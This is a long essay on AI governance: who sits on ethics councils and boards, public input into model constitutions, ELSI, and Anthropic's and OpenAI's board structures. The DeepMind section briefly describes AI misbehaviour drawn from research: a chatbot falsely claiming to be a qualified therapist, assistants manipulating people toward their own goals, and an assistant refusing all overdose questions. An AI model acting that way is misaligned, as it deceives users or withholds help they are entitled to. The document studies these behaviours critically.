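This is decent evidence that a minority of outside directors would not ruin an AI company, but it also suggests that they would not change much. German worker directors are elected by their colleagues, usually also sit on the works council (the elected body that represents staff in the workplace), and can get training from unions. A lone "public" director would have none of that support. However, the studies did not measure whether products became safer, and most of the German firms had fewer than 500 employees. Supervisory boards also decide many matters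 unanimously, so worker directors may have influenced decisions before the vote in ways that wages do not show.

### Google's advisory council

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of 2019 had no vote on anything, but it caused the best-known dispute about who should sit on an AI ethics body. Google announced it on March 26. Its members were to meet four times a year and write reports on the company's AI projects. Google (2019) listed eight:

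- Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy, at Carnegie Mellon University
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in South Africa
- Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath with degrees in psychology, who had worked on AI ethics since 1996
- William J. Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state and president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
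- De Kai, a computer scientist in Hong Kong and a pioneer of machine translation
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information at Oxford
- Dyan Gibbens, founder of Trumbull, an automation company working in energy and defence
- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank

In *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) describes how Google said it had chosen the members of ATEAC, its advisory council. It wanted a broad range of people who knew things its own staff did not, and who would criticise it bluntly but also listen and change their minds. Bryson's contacts at Google said no member was there to represent a particular class of people. The council was to spend its whole first meeting testing a draft policy on face recognition.

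Acquisti pulled out over the first weekend. Business Insider describes this as stepping down, while DevClass says he declined the invitation. His stated reason, that the council was not "the right forum for me to engage in this important work", does not mention James. On April 1 a group of employees published a letter demanding James's removal. James had campaigned against the Equality Act, a proposed federal law against discrimination towards LGBTQ people. According to Gay City News' *Google Employees Slam Heritage Foundation Prez’s New Role*, James had warned that the act would open women's bathrooms and sports teams to "biological males". Segal (2019) counted 2,476 employee signatures, and Common Dreams (2019) reports that more than 300 people outside the company also signed.

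Gibbens drew criticism too. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s AI council faces blowback over a conservative member* explains that thousands of Google employees had already protested against supplying the US Air Force with AI for drone images. The council never met. Google cancelled it on April 4, nine days after the announcement, saying that it could not work as intended "in the current environment", according to Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*.

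The employees had ended it without holding a seat of any kind, but protest is risky. Later that month, two employees accused Google of retaliating against them for their organising, which included a walkout of some 20,000 people the previous November (Kowitt, 2019, *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts*). A director has at least some protection, because a manager cannot remove them from the board for objecting to a decision.

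### Whether James should have had a seat

James (2019), in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, argues that Google was wrong to refuse political breadth. James writes that conservatives depend on Google to reach audiences and worry that it suppresses their views, so its invitation to James reassured them. When Google gave in to a "rage mob", James argues, it lost that trust and denied the other members the chance to question James about the views they disliked.

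Much of this is right, since Google's products affect conservatives as much as anyone, and a council without any would struggle to claim that it reflected the public. However, no conservatives had chosen James, and Google had said that nobody was there to represent a class. That leaves knowledge as the ground for the seat. Google's biography of James describes a long career in government and public policy but no work on technology. The same is true of its biography of Burns, whose appointment provoked no petition, so the employees weren't objecting to a lack of expertise either.

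Google employees objected that the company had seated someone hostile to people its systems might harm. *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James*, published in extract by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, argues that the harms of AI follow older patterns of discrimination, and that Google should put "representatives from vulnerable communities at the center of decision-making". The employees also rejected the defence that James added diversity of thought. The first item on the council's agenda strengthens their case, because software that sorts faces by sex can misclassify transgender people, and a member who opposed legal protection for them might have given those errors little weight.

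The employees seem to have had the better argument on this appointment. Google could have found a conservative who had studied technology policy and had not recently campaigned against one of the groups concerned. But their argument does not support a general rule, because a company that barred everyone who opposes a group's legal claims would exclude many religious believers, who also use its products and are affected by them. Removing James would also not have met the employees' demand, since Google had appointed none of the other members to speak for a vulnerable community.

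Google made the dispute harder to resolve by mixing expertise and representation as grounds for membership. James would have had little claim to join a panel of experts on face recognition. A panel meant to reflect a cross-section of American opinion would have needed several conservatives, and someone other than Google to choose at least some of the members.

### Demographic variety and variety of judgement

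Critics have also attacked advisory groups for being too narrow. In May 2024 Meta named four outside advisers on AI and technology: Patrick Collison of Stripe, Tobi Lütke of Shopify, the former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman and the investor Charlie Songhurst. All four were white men who had made their careers in the business of technology and in investment.

A common reply is that demographic variety does not guarantee variety of judgement. Four women from the same investment firms might have given Meta much the same advice. James shows how far identity and opinion can diverge. At 12, James was one of about two dozen Black children who integrated a white school in Richmond, Virginia, where other pupils stuck them with pins and pushed them down the stairs. Someone choosing members only by race and sex, to include people who had experienced discrimination, might well have picked James.

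The reply is correct, but it does not excuse Meta's choice, because the four also shared an occupation. People in different circumstances notice different things, even if nobody can predict their opinions from their identity. For example, Amanda Askell, the philosopher who leads the team shaping the character of Anthropic's model Claude, says in W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* that someone pointed out that Claude avoided mentioning religion to grieving people unless they brought it up, although many religious people would find such a mention helpful. Askell hopes to consult people from the major religious groups and political perspectives in the United States, and then in other countries.

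### Asking the public directly

A company can avoid hand-picking representatives by asking a sample of the public. The best-documented attempt is Collective Constitutional AI, a project of Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles, and the project tested letting the public write that list. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, sex, income and region. The participants proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them.

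To choose among the statements, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they vote, which here produced two groups. It then estimates the chance that a random member of each group agrees with a statement, and multiplies the results:

consensus = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B).

The cut-off was a consensus score of about 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each. Suppose a statement has the support of 95% of the larger group, which had about 65% of the participants, but only 40% of the smaller group. Its overall support is about 76%, but its consensus score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, so it fails.

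*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. That objection is too simple, since a large minority could block a statement. But the formula protects only people who vote as a bloc. Blind users scattered across both groups, for example, would be a small minority in each, and the other members could outvote them every time.

In this case the public served disabled people rather well. About half the ideas in its constitution matched Anthropic's existing one. The rest put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities, a useful concern that Anthropic's list had not specifically addressed. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did equally well at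 mathematics and language. People who tried both models noticed little difference.

However, the researchers kept a good deal of control. They cut the 1,127 statements to 275, mostly by removing duplicates, nonsense and abuse. They also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything, although whether it should is a moral question on which the public may have a view. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, and their recruiting firm could not balance the sample by race. They also did not ask participants how to settle conflicts between principles, and left that to the model. Most participants would probably agree that a medical assistant should be both careful and helpful, but a company could not work out from that how many dangerous answers to accept.

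OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes how the company chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants in 113 countries and gave each $100,000 to test ways of involving the public. One team produced policies on difficult topics, including vaccines, that over 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported. But several teams found that opinions shifted from one day to the next, and that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others. In one team's sessions, a small group always felt strongly that the assistant should not refuse certain questions, and majority voting overrode them.

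OpenAI then set up a team to build public input into its models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported on about 1,000 people in 19 countries who had ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. A model that ranked the same answers by the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. The rankings differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the rankings suggested, postponed others and rejected others after internal review. It did not ask the participants whether the proposed changes matched what they had meant, and it acknowledged that such an automated process might not have enough legitimacy.

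The 80% is reassuring about the rules but is little evidence of who is in charge. If a company follows the public when the two agree and makes its own decision when they disagree, the public has only an advisory role.

Anthropic consulted people with relevant knowledge on its 84-page constitution, published in January 2026. According to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), more than a dozen outsiders reviewed it, including a lecturer in law, a California judge, a Vatican official and the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain. Zittrain noted that Anthropic openly says its constitution does not come "from the governed".

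Several writers proposed stronger forms of public control in 2026. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would spend three months learning about AI and then choose three model constitutions. Companies would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts. Landemore and Tang want a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, to help set the pace of AI development. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, would have the public define values and priorities while experts handle technical implementation. The experience of Collective Constitutional AI suggests that this division, though attractive, is hard to maintain, because the researchers who turned the public's statements into training instructions had to make choices about values.

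Frazier's council would have leverage without holding any board seats, because a company that refused its constitutions would have to give up the contracts.

### Nine seats, filled three ways

Suppose the company with the medical assistant from the previous section has a nine-member board that must decide how much harm to accept before releasing the assistant.

| Ground | The nine seats | Who is left out |
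|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Two engineers, two physicians, a statistician, a security specialist, a social scientist, an ethicist and a finance expert | Patients as such; people without a doctor; anyone who disputes the list of relevant subjects |
| Being affected | Three patients with different illnesses, a carer, a person without a doctor, a recent immigrant, an emergency nurse, an employee and a contractor who labels data | People too ill to serve; future patients; probably anyone who can check the test statistics |
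| Choice by a public | Nine adults drawn at random from one country | Children; users abroad; most small groups; probably every specialist |

An ethicist gets a seat only when seats are given for expertise. When they are given for representation, someone has to decide who can represent patients, for example that a carer can and a pharmacist cannot, and whoever decides has much of the power that the patients were supposed to get.

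Nine people are too few to represent small groups reliably, even in the third row, which looks the most democratic. If one adult in ten has no regular doctor, a random draw of nine will include none of them 39% of the time (0.9⁹). If a disease affects one adult in a hundred, the draw will include no one who has it 91% of the time. A council of 100, like Frazier's, would almost always include someone without a regular doctor, but would still have no patient with the disease 37% of the time. An election may do no better, because a majority that votes together can win all nine seats.

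Splitting the board into three experts, three affected people and three members of the public would give each group a voice, but any two groups could outvote the third. The German evidence suggests that a third of the seats would achieve little on its own. A company could instead let a large, randomly chosen panel elect those three directors and remove them if they ignored it. The directors would then answer to the panel, as worker directors answer to workers, and the ethicist could advise them without pretending to be one of them.

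## Taking part from the start or being consulted later

Whether ethicists have a seat as experts or as someone's representatives, they may arrive too late to change much. Many people therefore want ethicists and social scientists to take part from the start. Their argument runs:

1. Choices made early in the life of a technology limit what people can change later.
2. Some moral problems are visible while those choices are still open.
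3. Ethicists and social scientists who are present at that point can change the choices.

Conclusion: Companies should include them from the start, not just consult them later.

Premise 1 is true of only some choices. A company can change a filter after launch, as Anthropic did when it loosened Fable 5's biology filter about two months later. But if a company lets people download a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot get the copies back. Choices about training data are only partly reversible. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) explains that a language model can leak private details because they were in its training data. The developer can remove them before training or restrict access to the model afterwards, but restricting access leaves the details in the model.

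A product also becomes harder to change once customers depend on it. If hospitals have reorganised their work around an AI medical assistant, withdrawing it may harm patients too. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that when harms spread quickly between systems, people who wait for better information may act too late for any remedy to work.

### The Collingridge dilemma

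In 1980 David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's development, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", as he wrote in a passage quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025). By the time people can see what is wrong, change is slow and expensive.

The dilemma supports premise 1 because a technology is hard to change by the time its problems are obvious. It threatens premise 2 because, if nobody can foresee the problems, an ethicist who is there on the first day has nothing useful to say. Websites that recommend posts or videos are a plausible example. Their engineers could easily have trained the first systems on something other than clicks, but by the time the effects on misinformation were obvious, the companies' income depended on keeping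 people clicking.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out: keep the rules flexible enough to follow new evidence, or study possible futures as early as possible. Engineers can also try to make the technology itself flexible, but de Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, doubts that this is enough. Designers still need some foresight about what they will want to change. In practice, flexibility often becomes just a periodic review. Some dangers also come from a technology's core ability, as with a quantum computer powerful enough to break today's encryption.

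The dilemma is less severe if some of the missing knowledge already exists. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) argues that Collingridge identified a timing problem but did not explain why people lack the knowledge. It adds that often no single person in an organisation has all of it. An engineer may know that a medical assistant does badly on slang, while a nurse knows which patients describe chest pain in slang. Someone who talks to both could spot the danger before launch without predicting how AI will develop.

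Companies also don't need to be certain. Suppose the medical assistant's maker could add a way to pass worried patients to a nurse. This costs *E* = $300,000 before launch, but *L* = $6 million afterwards, when hospitals have connected their own systems. If *p* is the chance that the company will turn out to need the feature, building it early is cheaper on average when

*E* < *p* × *L*,

which here means when *p* is above 5%. An ethicist could be wrong about 19 such problems in every 20 and the company would still break even. If it also counts the harm to patients before a late fix is ready, and values that harm at $4 million, 3% is enough.

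This works for cheap precautions, but it does not help much when the only early remedy is to abandon the product, or when the technology is still too vague for anyone to estimate *p*, even roughly.

For that stage, de Jong, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, recommends that ethicists focus on the promises people make about a technology, the assumptions behind those promises, and who gets to decide what the future should look like. She distinguishes this from assessing the technology's likely consequences, and matches the two approaches to a nine-step scale of technical maturity that NASA invented. On steps 1 to 3, from first research to proof of concept, ethicists should mostly examine the promises. On steps 4 to 6, when prototypes exist, they can begin to assess consequences, which should become their main focus on steps 7 to 9, as the technology enters use.

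Before anyone has built the medical assistant, for example, an ethicist cannot estimate how many dangerous answers it will give, but they can ask why the company thinks software is the right response to a shortage of doctors. This division of labour is sensible, though de Jong argues for it on conceptual grounds and does not test whether developers would listen. AI companies may also go from prototype to mass release in months, which leaves little time for the middle steps.

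### Ethics in the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project, which mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, is a large-scale test of including ethics researchers early. In October 1988 James Watson, the project's first head at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), promised to spend 3% to 5% of the project's budget on ethics. According to *Self critical federal science*, he decided this alone, while answering a reporter's question at a press conference.

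The resulting programme was called ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that the programme began with 3% of the NIH genome budget and reached 5% in 1991. Congress made 5% the legal minimum in 1993. Annual spending rose from $1.57 million in 1990 to about $23 million in 2021. *Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The Elsi Experiment* (Benowitz, 2014) counts more than 480 funded projects and nearly $317 million in grants. The European Union started a programme partly modelled on ELSI in 1994, according to *Adapt or perish?*.

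The programme's researchers saw some important problems early. At a workshop in January 1991, they chose four priorities: when to introduce genetic tests into medicine, how to keep genetic information private, how to stop employers and insurers from discriminating, and how the project might change ideas of disease and normality. Dolan and colleagues list ELSI research among the influences on consent forms, NIH rules for sharing data, the law against genetic discrimination that Congress passed in 2008, and the Supreme Court's decision against patents on human genes.

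This supports premise 2, since the researchers had identified discrimination as a problem 17 years before the law passed. However, they had precedents to work from. Eugenic sterilisation programmes had shown what governments might do with ideas about heredity, and screening for sickle cell disease had raised worries about stigma. A law that takes 17 years to pass also has many causes, so nobody can say how much ELSI contributed.

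Premise 3 held up less well. The programme's working group could propose policy but not decide it. Hanna (1995) notes in *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program* that the genome centre's director could dismiss any member except the chair at will. One member, Thomas Murray, warned in 1992 that experts in medicine, ethics or law lacked "the moral and political authority to decide what ought to be done".

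The limits became obvious in 1996, when Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed the group's plan for a book on behavioural genetics. Lori Andrews, the law professor who chaired the group, resigned and accused the centre of interfering in the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions but said its autonomy had to have some limits. Troy Duster, the sociologist who temporarily replaced Andrews, said it was absurd to spend 95% on mapping genes and 5% on studying the consequences, and suggested 50:50. After an outside review recommended a new structure, the remaining members resigned too. Dolan and colleagues leave open whether Collins meant to curb the group, because other federal committees took over much of its policy work.

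*Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* recounts the philosopher Philip Kitcher's objection that ELSI paid too much attention to social consequences and too little to steering the research itself. Kitcher also thought that a programme inside the project could not criticise it independently. Jean McEwen, ELSI's director, told Benowitz that the programme's greatest influence had been on how scientists conduct genomic research. Kitcher and McEwen can both be right, because ELSI helped change how scientists asked for consent and described ethnic groups, but the working group could not slow or redirect the sequencing.

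Watson may have wanted the group to lack power. "It kept us from being attacked," he said of the programme, according to *Grand Challenges in Global Health*. Andrews recalled him saying that he had wanted "a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done". But people who had worked closely with Watson described him as sincere, and one member of the group said he had insisted on including Jonathan Beckwith, a biologist sceptical of the project. Watson's motive probably mattered less than the group's lack of power. Even if he was sincere, he left the group dependent on whoever ran the centre next.

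### Social scientists in the laboratory

Constructive technology assessment, which Dutch researchers developed in the 1980s, tries to influence design more directly. Developers meet users and other interested people while the product can still be changed, so they can act on what they learn. They often discuss scenarios of how the product might be used, but if it does not exist yet, they may have only guesses to discuss. De Jong cites a review that found 35 methods of doing ethics in research and innovation, and notes that none has become dominant.

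Erik Fisher of Arizona State University places social scientists or humanities scholars in laboratories, a method called socio-technical integration research. The visitor regularly asks a scientist about a decision the scientist is about to make. They discuss the decision, what affects it, the alternatives and the probable consequences of each. The visitor asks questions but is not supposed to recommend anything. Fisher and colleagues look for cases where a value or assumption affects the work unnoticed, the scientist then notices it, and finally the scientist deliberately changes something.

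Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn (2026), in *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, tried this for 12 weeks in a large German research project. They recruited five early-career researchers in virology, physics and engineering, one of whom dropped out after five weeks for lack of time. When first asked who had a stake in the work, one of the remaining four named only project partners and companies, but at the end included anyone who uses public spaces. Another changed their attitude to science communication, and a third showed more empathy for the public's reactions to scientific advice.

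Changes in the work itself were harder to find. Yaddanapudi and colleagues list changes in behaviour for three of the four participants, but only one of these concerned the connection between science and society, while the others concerned individual research practices. The study also had no comparison group, and participants who had answered questions about society for 12 weeks may have worked out what the interviewer hoped to hear.

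This modestly supports premise 3. A visitor with no authority can affect what scientists notice, and sometimes what they do, by talking with them regularly. But the scientists were junior researchers thinking about their own decisions, and no competitor was about to release the same product.

### Iason Gabriel at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is a better test of the effects of commercial pressure. Gabriel, whose 2020 argument about choosing values for AI was discussed earlier, has worked there since 2017 and was for a time the only philosopher at a leading AI company. TNW's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, which summarises a Guardian profile, describes his job as anticipating the ethical consequences of what the engineers were building. He now leads DeepMind's Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team, according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Oxford Philosophy,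 Law, and Politics Colloquium*. DeepMind has since hired other philosophers, including Shevlin (2026).

Gabriel arrived seven years after DeepMind's founding but five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At least one founder, Shane Legg, supported the idea. He told the Guardian that a company making a widget might not need a moral philosopher, but one serious about artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at many intellectual tasks, should consider moral questions important (Dagens reprints the remark).

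Gabriel and Weidinger were among the 23 people who wrote the 2021 survey of language models' risks. The group began work in autumn 2020, finished the survey in summer 2021 and published it that December, almost a year before ChatGPT was released. The survey described 21 risks, from leaks of private information to more convincing scams, and marked each as already observed or only anticipated.

They classified the dangers of chatbots that seem human as anticipated. Users might trust such a chatbot too much, confide private thoughts in it or rely on it for psychotherapy. In one invented example, the chatbot tells an anxious user that it is a fully qualified therapist. In April 2024, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues) listed pretending to have feelings among the problems that chatbots already had.

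That is good evidence for premise 2, although the researchers had something to study. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, was already available, and experiments with simpler chatbots had shown that people respond socially to a humanlike program even when they know it is not a person. The technology was somewhere in the middle of de Jong's scale. Weidinger and colleagues left out risks that depended on abilities several years away, and warned that they had probably missed some that would become apparent only later.

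The 2024 report is 267 pages long and has 57 authors, most of them at Google. It deals with assistants that plan and carry out tasks for a user. AI researchers often treat alignment as a relationship between a system and the person or group it serves. Gabriel and colleagues argue that it has four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours:

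- itself over the user or society, for example by manipulating people to reach its own goals
- the user over society, for example by helping one person dominate others
- the developer over the user or society, for example by making users dependent because that is profitable
- society over the user, for example by restricting people too much in the name of national security

It is also misaligned if it harms the user or society without benefiting anyone, as when it simply breaks.

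Asking whose interests an assistant favours is more useful than asking whether it obeys. A medical assistant that keeps an anxious person talking in order to sell more subscriptions may be doing what the person asks, but it favours the developer. If it refuses every question about overdoses because a few users might misuse the answers, it may favour society too much over a worried parent.

The main difficulty is deciding what "disproportionately" means. Gabriel and colleagues say that principles from a fair public process should settle what is proportionate, so the answer depends on methods of public consultation and is subject to their limits. They do take one clear position that a company might dislike, which is that it is not a moral failure for an assistant to favour the user at the developer's expense, for example through strong privacy protection, though it may be unprofitable.

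### What changed at Google

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, used Weidinger and colleagues' list as the starting point for its own classification, partly because the list was among the most cited.

The evidence that Gabriel's work affected Google's products is second-hand. TNW cites the Guardian as saying that Google trains its models, including the Gemini family, not to pretend to be people "partly thanks to" his work. The claim is plausible, since Gabriel's team had warned about this behavior, but TNW does not say which rule changed, when, or what the engineers would have done otherwise. It also does not name any launch that the team delayed or stopped.

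The pressure to launch grew after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Google consolidated much of its AI work under DeepMind as competition intensified, according to Dagens, and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has described the race as "wartime". Gabriel and colleagues warn in their report that developers may find it profitable to move quickly instead of doing adequate analysis, and that companies may build assistants that people like but that are not good for them.

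Jennifer Prendki, formerly head of AI data at DeepMind, said on a podcast from The Transmitter (2025) that ethicists should be making decisions, but described AI as extremely centred on computer science. Prendki had been surrounded by computer scientists when deciding which data went into models such as Gemini. This is one person's recollection, and it does not prove that nobody consulted the ethics team. Still, training data is one of the choices that premise 1 is about, and DeepMind had employed a philosopher for years by the time it trained Gemini, so an ethicist who joins a company early may still have no part in its early choices.

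### Capture, speculation and approval

Critics of early inclusion worry that ethicists who spend years with the same colleagues, and perhaps own shares, may adopt the company's outlook. Some critics made a similar charge against ELSI, the Human Genome Project's ethics program. They argued that because its money came from the genome budget, its researchers had no choice but to help make the science acceptable to the public.

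Gabriel and colleagues' willingness to list harms that developers profit from is some evidence against this. But a company can tolerate general criticism in a long report more easily than an objection to next month's launch. Late consultation doesn't solve the problem either, since a consultant knows less about the product and may want another contract. A company could combine the two by employing permanent staff who know the projects and bringing in outsiders for a fixed period while a university pays their salaries. Yaddanapudi, who carried out the interviews in Germany, worked for a research institute, not for the scientists.

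The philosopher Alfred Nordmann makes a different complaint, that ethicists tend to treat what might happen as if it were already happening, and then spend years on unlikely products while neglecting problems that people have now. Some commentators on ELSI also complained of "ethics hype" that misinforms the public and turns it against promising research. Nordmann and other critics accept that ethics needs some speculation, as long as it is controlled. Weidinger and colleagues' labels are a good way to control it, because readers can see which risks are forecasts and check them later.

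Caution about speculation also has a drawback, because ethicists who wait until an ability is no longer speculative will have little time to influence the response. Weidinger and colleagues set aside abilities that they expected to be several years away. Five years after they finished, Fable 5 already needed its biology filter.

The most serious objection is that an ethicist's presence can lend approval to a project that should not begin. ELSI's researchers could study almost any consequence of the genome project, but the project was going ahead whatever they found. Bioethicists feared at the time that the funding would turn their attention from the project itself to its applications. Helen King, who sets DeepMind's strategy for responsible AI, compared the work to making a knife, in that the maker cannot control how people use it but can cover the blade and warn them. Her comparison leaves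 out the question of whether the company should build the technology at all.

Supporters can reply that staying away does not stop the project either, and leaves the staff with one fewer critic. This is a fair reply when the outcome depends on details, such as how a medical assistant handles emergencies, but much weaker when the ethicist thinks no version of the project would be acceptable. Their work on the details could then make a bad project look better without making it acceptable, and opposing it from outside would be better. An ethicist who does join should have a mandate that covers whether to proceed, and the freedom to resign and say why. Andrews used that freedom, and the outside review of ELSI followed within months.

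### Early in the company or early in each project

"From the start" can mean from the founding of the company or from the beginning of each project. An ethicist present at the founding can influence the charter, the choice of investors and how the company plans to make money. These are hard to change later because investors and employees come to rely on them. To have this influence, the ethicist must be a founder, a director or a senior employee before the first large financing deal. Most of today's leading AI companies passed that point years ago.

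Any company can still bring ethicists into its next project early, but it has to do so again for every project, so it needs a procedure that does not depend on a sympathetic manager. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) recommends allowing time for reflection throughout design, development and deployment, and for returning to earlier steps when a problem appears late. This might look as follows for the medical assistant.

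| Stage | What people can know | A question worth asking | What the company must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Aims and assumptions | Why is software the answer to a shortage of doctors? | Notice of the proposal, and permission to advise against it |
| Data and training | Where the data comes from and what training rewards | Will rewarding satisfied users teach the assistant to reassure people who are seriously ill? | A part in the discussion before the company pays for training |
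| Prototype | Error rates and how test patients behave | Which patients receive the dangerous answers? | Test results, and time and money to retrain |
| After release | Actual use and complaints | Are people skipping appointments they need? | Usage data, and a way to withdraw a feature |

Time is probably the hardest of these to get. Suppose retraining the assistant takes six weeks, and the ethicist first sees the test results four weeks before the planned launch. Even if the ethicist has attended every meeting since the proposal, the company can only add a filter or a warning unless it delays the launch.

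## Governing boards and trusts: seats with a vote

An ethics researcher who wants to delay a launch so that a model can be retrained usually has to persuade an executive, and executives answer to the board. A board seat with a vote therefore looks like the strongest position a company can offer an ethics researcher. As of October 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had an ethics researcher in such a seat, although both have created unusual governing bodies to protect a public mission.

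### Who holds the seats

OpenAI has two boards. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group, the company that makes ChatGPT, and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board. Anthropic has one board, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the directors.

| Governing body | Members by main career | Ethics researchers | Social scientists | AI safety researchers |
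|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation board, September 2026 (11) | Business and finance: Sam Altman, Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Adebayo Ogunlesi, David Vélez, Robin Vince. Law: Nicole Seligman. Medicine and philanthropy: Sue Desmond-Hellmann. Military and intelligence: Paul Nakasone. AI research: Zico Kolter, Paul Christiano | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| OpenAI Group board, September 2026 (9 with votes) | The same people without Kolter and Christiano, who attend as observers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
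| Anthropic board, October 7, 2026 (6, one seat vacant) | Business and finance: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei (chair), Yasmin Razavi, Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan. Business and government: Chris Liddell | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, October 21, 2026 (4, one seat vacant) | Global health: Neil Buddy Shah (chair). National security: Richard Fontaine. Economics: Ben Bernanke. Astrophysics: Christopher Stubbs | 0 | 1 | 0 |

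None of these 21 people is an ethics researcher, and Bernanke is the only social scientist. Two are safety researchers, or three if we count Dario Amodei, who did AI safety research before he co-founded Anthropic.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard (2026), its members are Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Neither is a specialist in AI safety or ethics, though Narasimhan's job has probably made him think harder than most directors about when a useful but dangerous product is ready for sale.

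OpenAI's latest business appointments follow a similar pattern. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Vélez, who founded the digital bank Nubank, and Vince, who runs the financial company BNY. Vince was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, so he has experience with rare, very large losses, though mainly to the firm and its clients.

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta have ordinary corporate boards, and the founders of both companies hold a majority of the votes through high-vote shares. The directors Alphabet's shareholders elected in 2025 included a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, Frances Arnold, and an economist, Roger Ferguson, but no ethicist. That year Meta gave board seats to Patrick Collison and Charlie Songhurst, two of the four businessmen it had named as outside advisers in 2024.

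### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust holds one special share, called Class T. It pays nothing and generally carries no vote on other matters, but it lets the trustees elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trustees own no stock in the company, serve one-year terms, and choose new trustees in consultation with Anthropic.

Anthropic justified the design in 2023 by pointing to externalities, the costs and benefits of a transaction for people who took no part in it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how it treats them, but the general public cannot and has no power over the directors. Anthropic wanted most of its directors to answer to someone with no financial interest in the outcome. It thought the Trust could, for example, make sure that the company's leaders had reasons to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of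 rushing to be first, but did not expect the Trust to interfere in ordinary commercial decisions.

The trustees have no direct say over a model. They also cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's report on Anthropic's listing prospectus. If they objected to a launch, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them with people more likely to vote against it. Finding four new directors could take months. The Trust can therefore influence the company's character over several years, but it is poorly suited to stopping an imminent launch.

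Anthropic's seven co-founders control most matters that the Trust does not. Through Founder LLC, they hold another special share, Class F, with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four founders control the share, because each has one vote in Founder LLC. The public has been able to buy shares since November 19, 2026, but public shareholders cannot outvote the founders on these matters or elect the Trust's directors.

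The Trust's majority on Anthropic's board has not been secure. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that, with Narasimhan's appointment, directors chosen by the Trust had become a majority. On May 22 one of them, the software entrepreneur Jay Kreps, resigned. According to the blogger loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the seat was still empty in early October, so the Trust had elected three of the six sitting directors. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, so for more than four months he could have decided any vote in which the Trust's three directors opposed the other three. There is no sign that the board ever split this way, and the trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat.

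According to Financial Express, the prospectus names four kinds of expertise for the trustees: AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Neither ethics nor social science as such is on the list. AI safety is, but none of the four trustees in October 2026 had made a career in that field. The original five had included Christiano, who then ran an AI alignment research organisation. Ewan Kingston, a professor who teaches business ethics, noticed the gap in 2026, when the Trust was down to three members. He thought the Trust could represent concerns about foreign policy and economic disruption quite well, but concerns about loss of control less well. He added, however, that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity.

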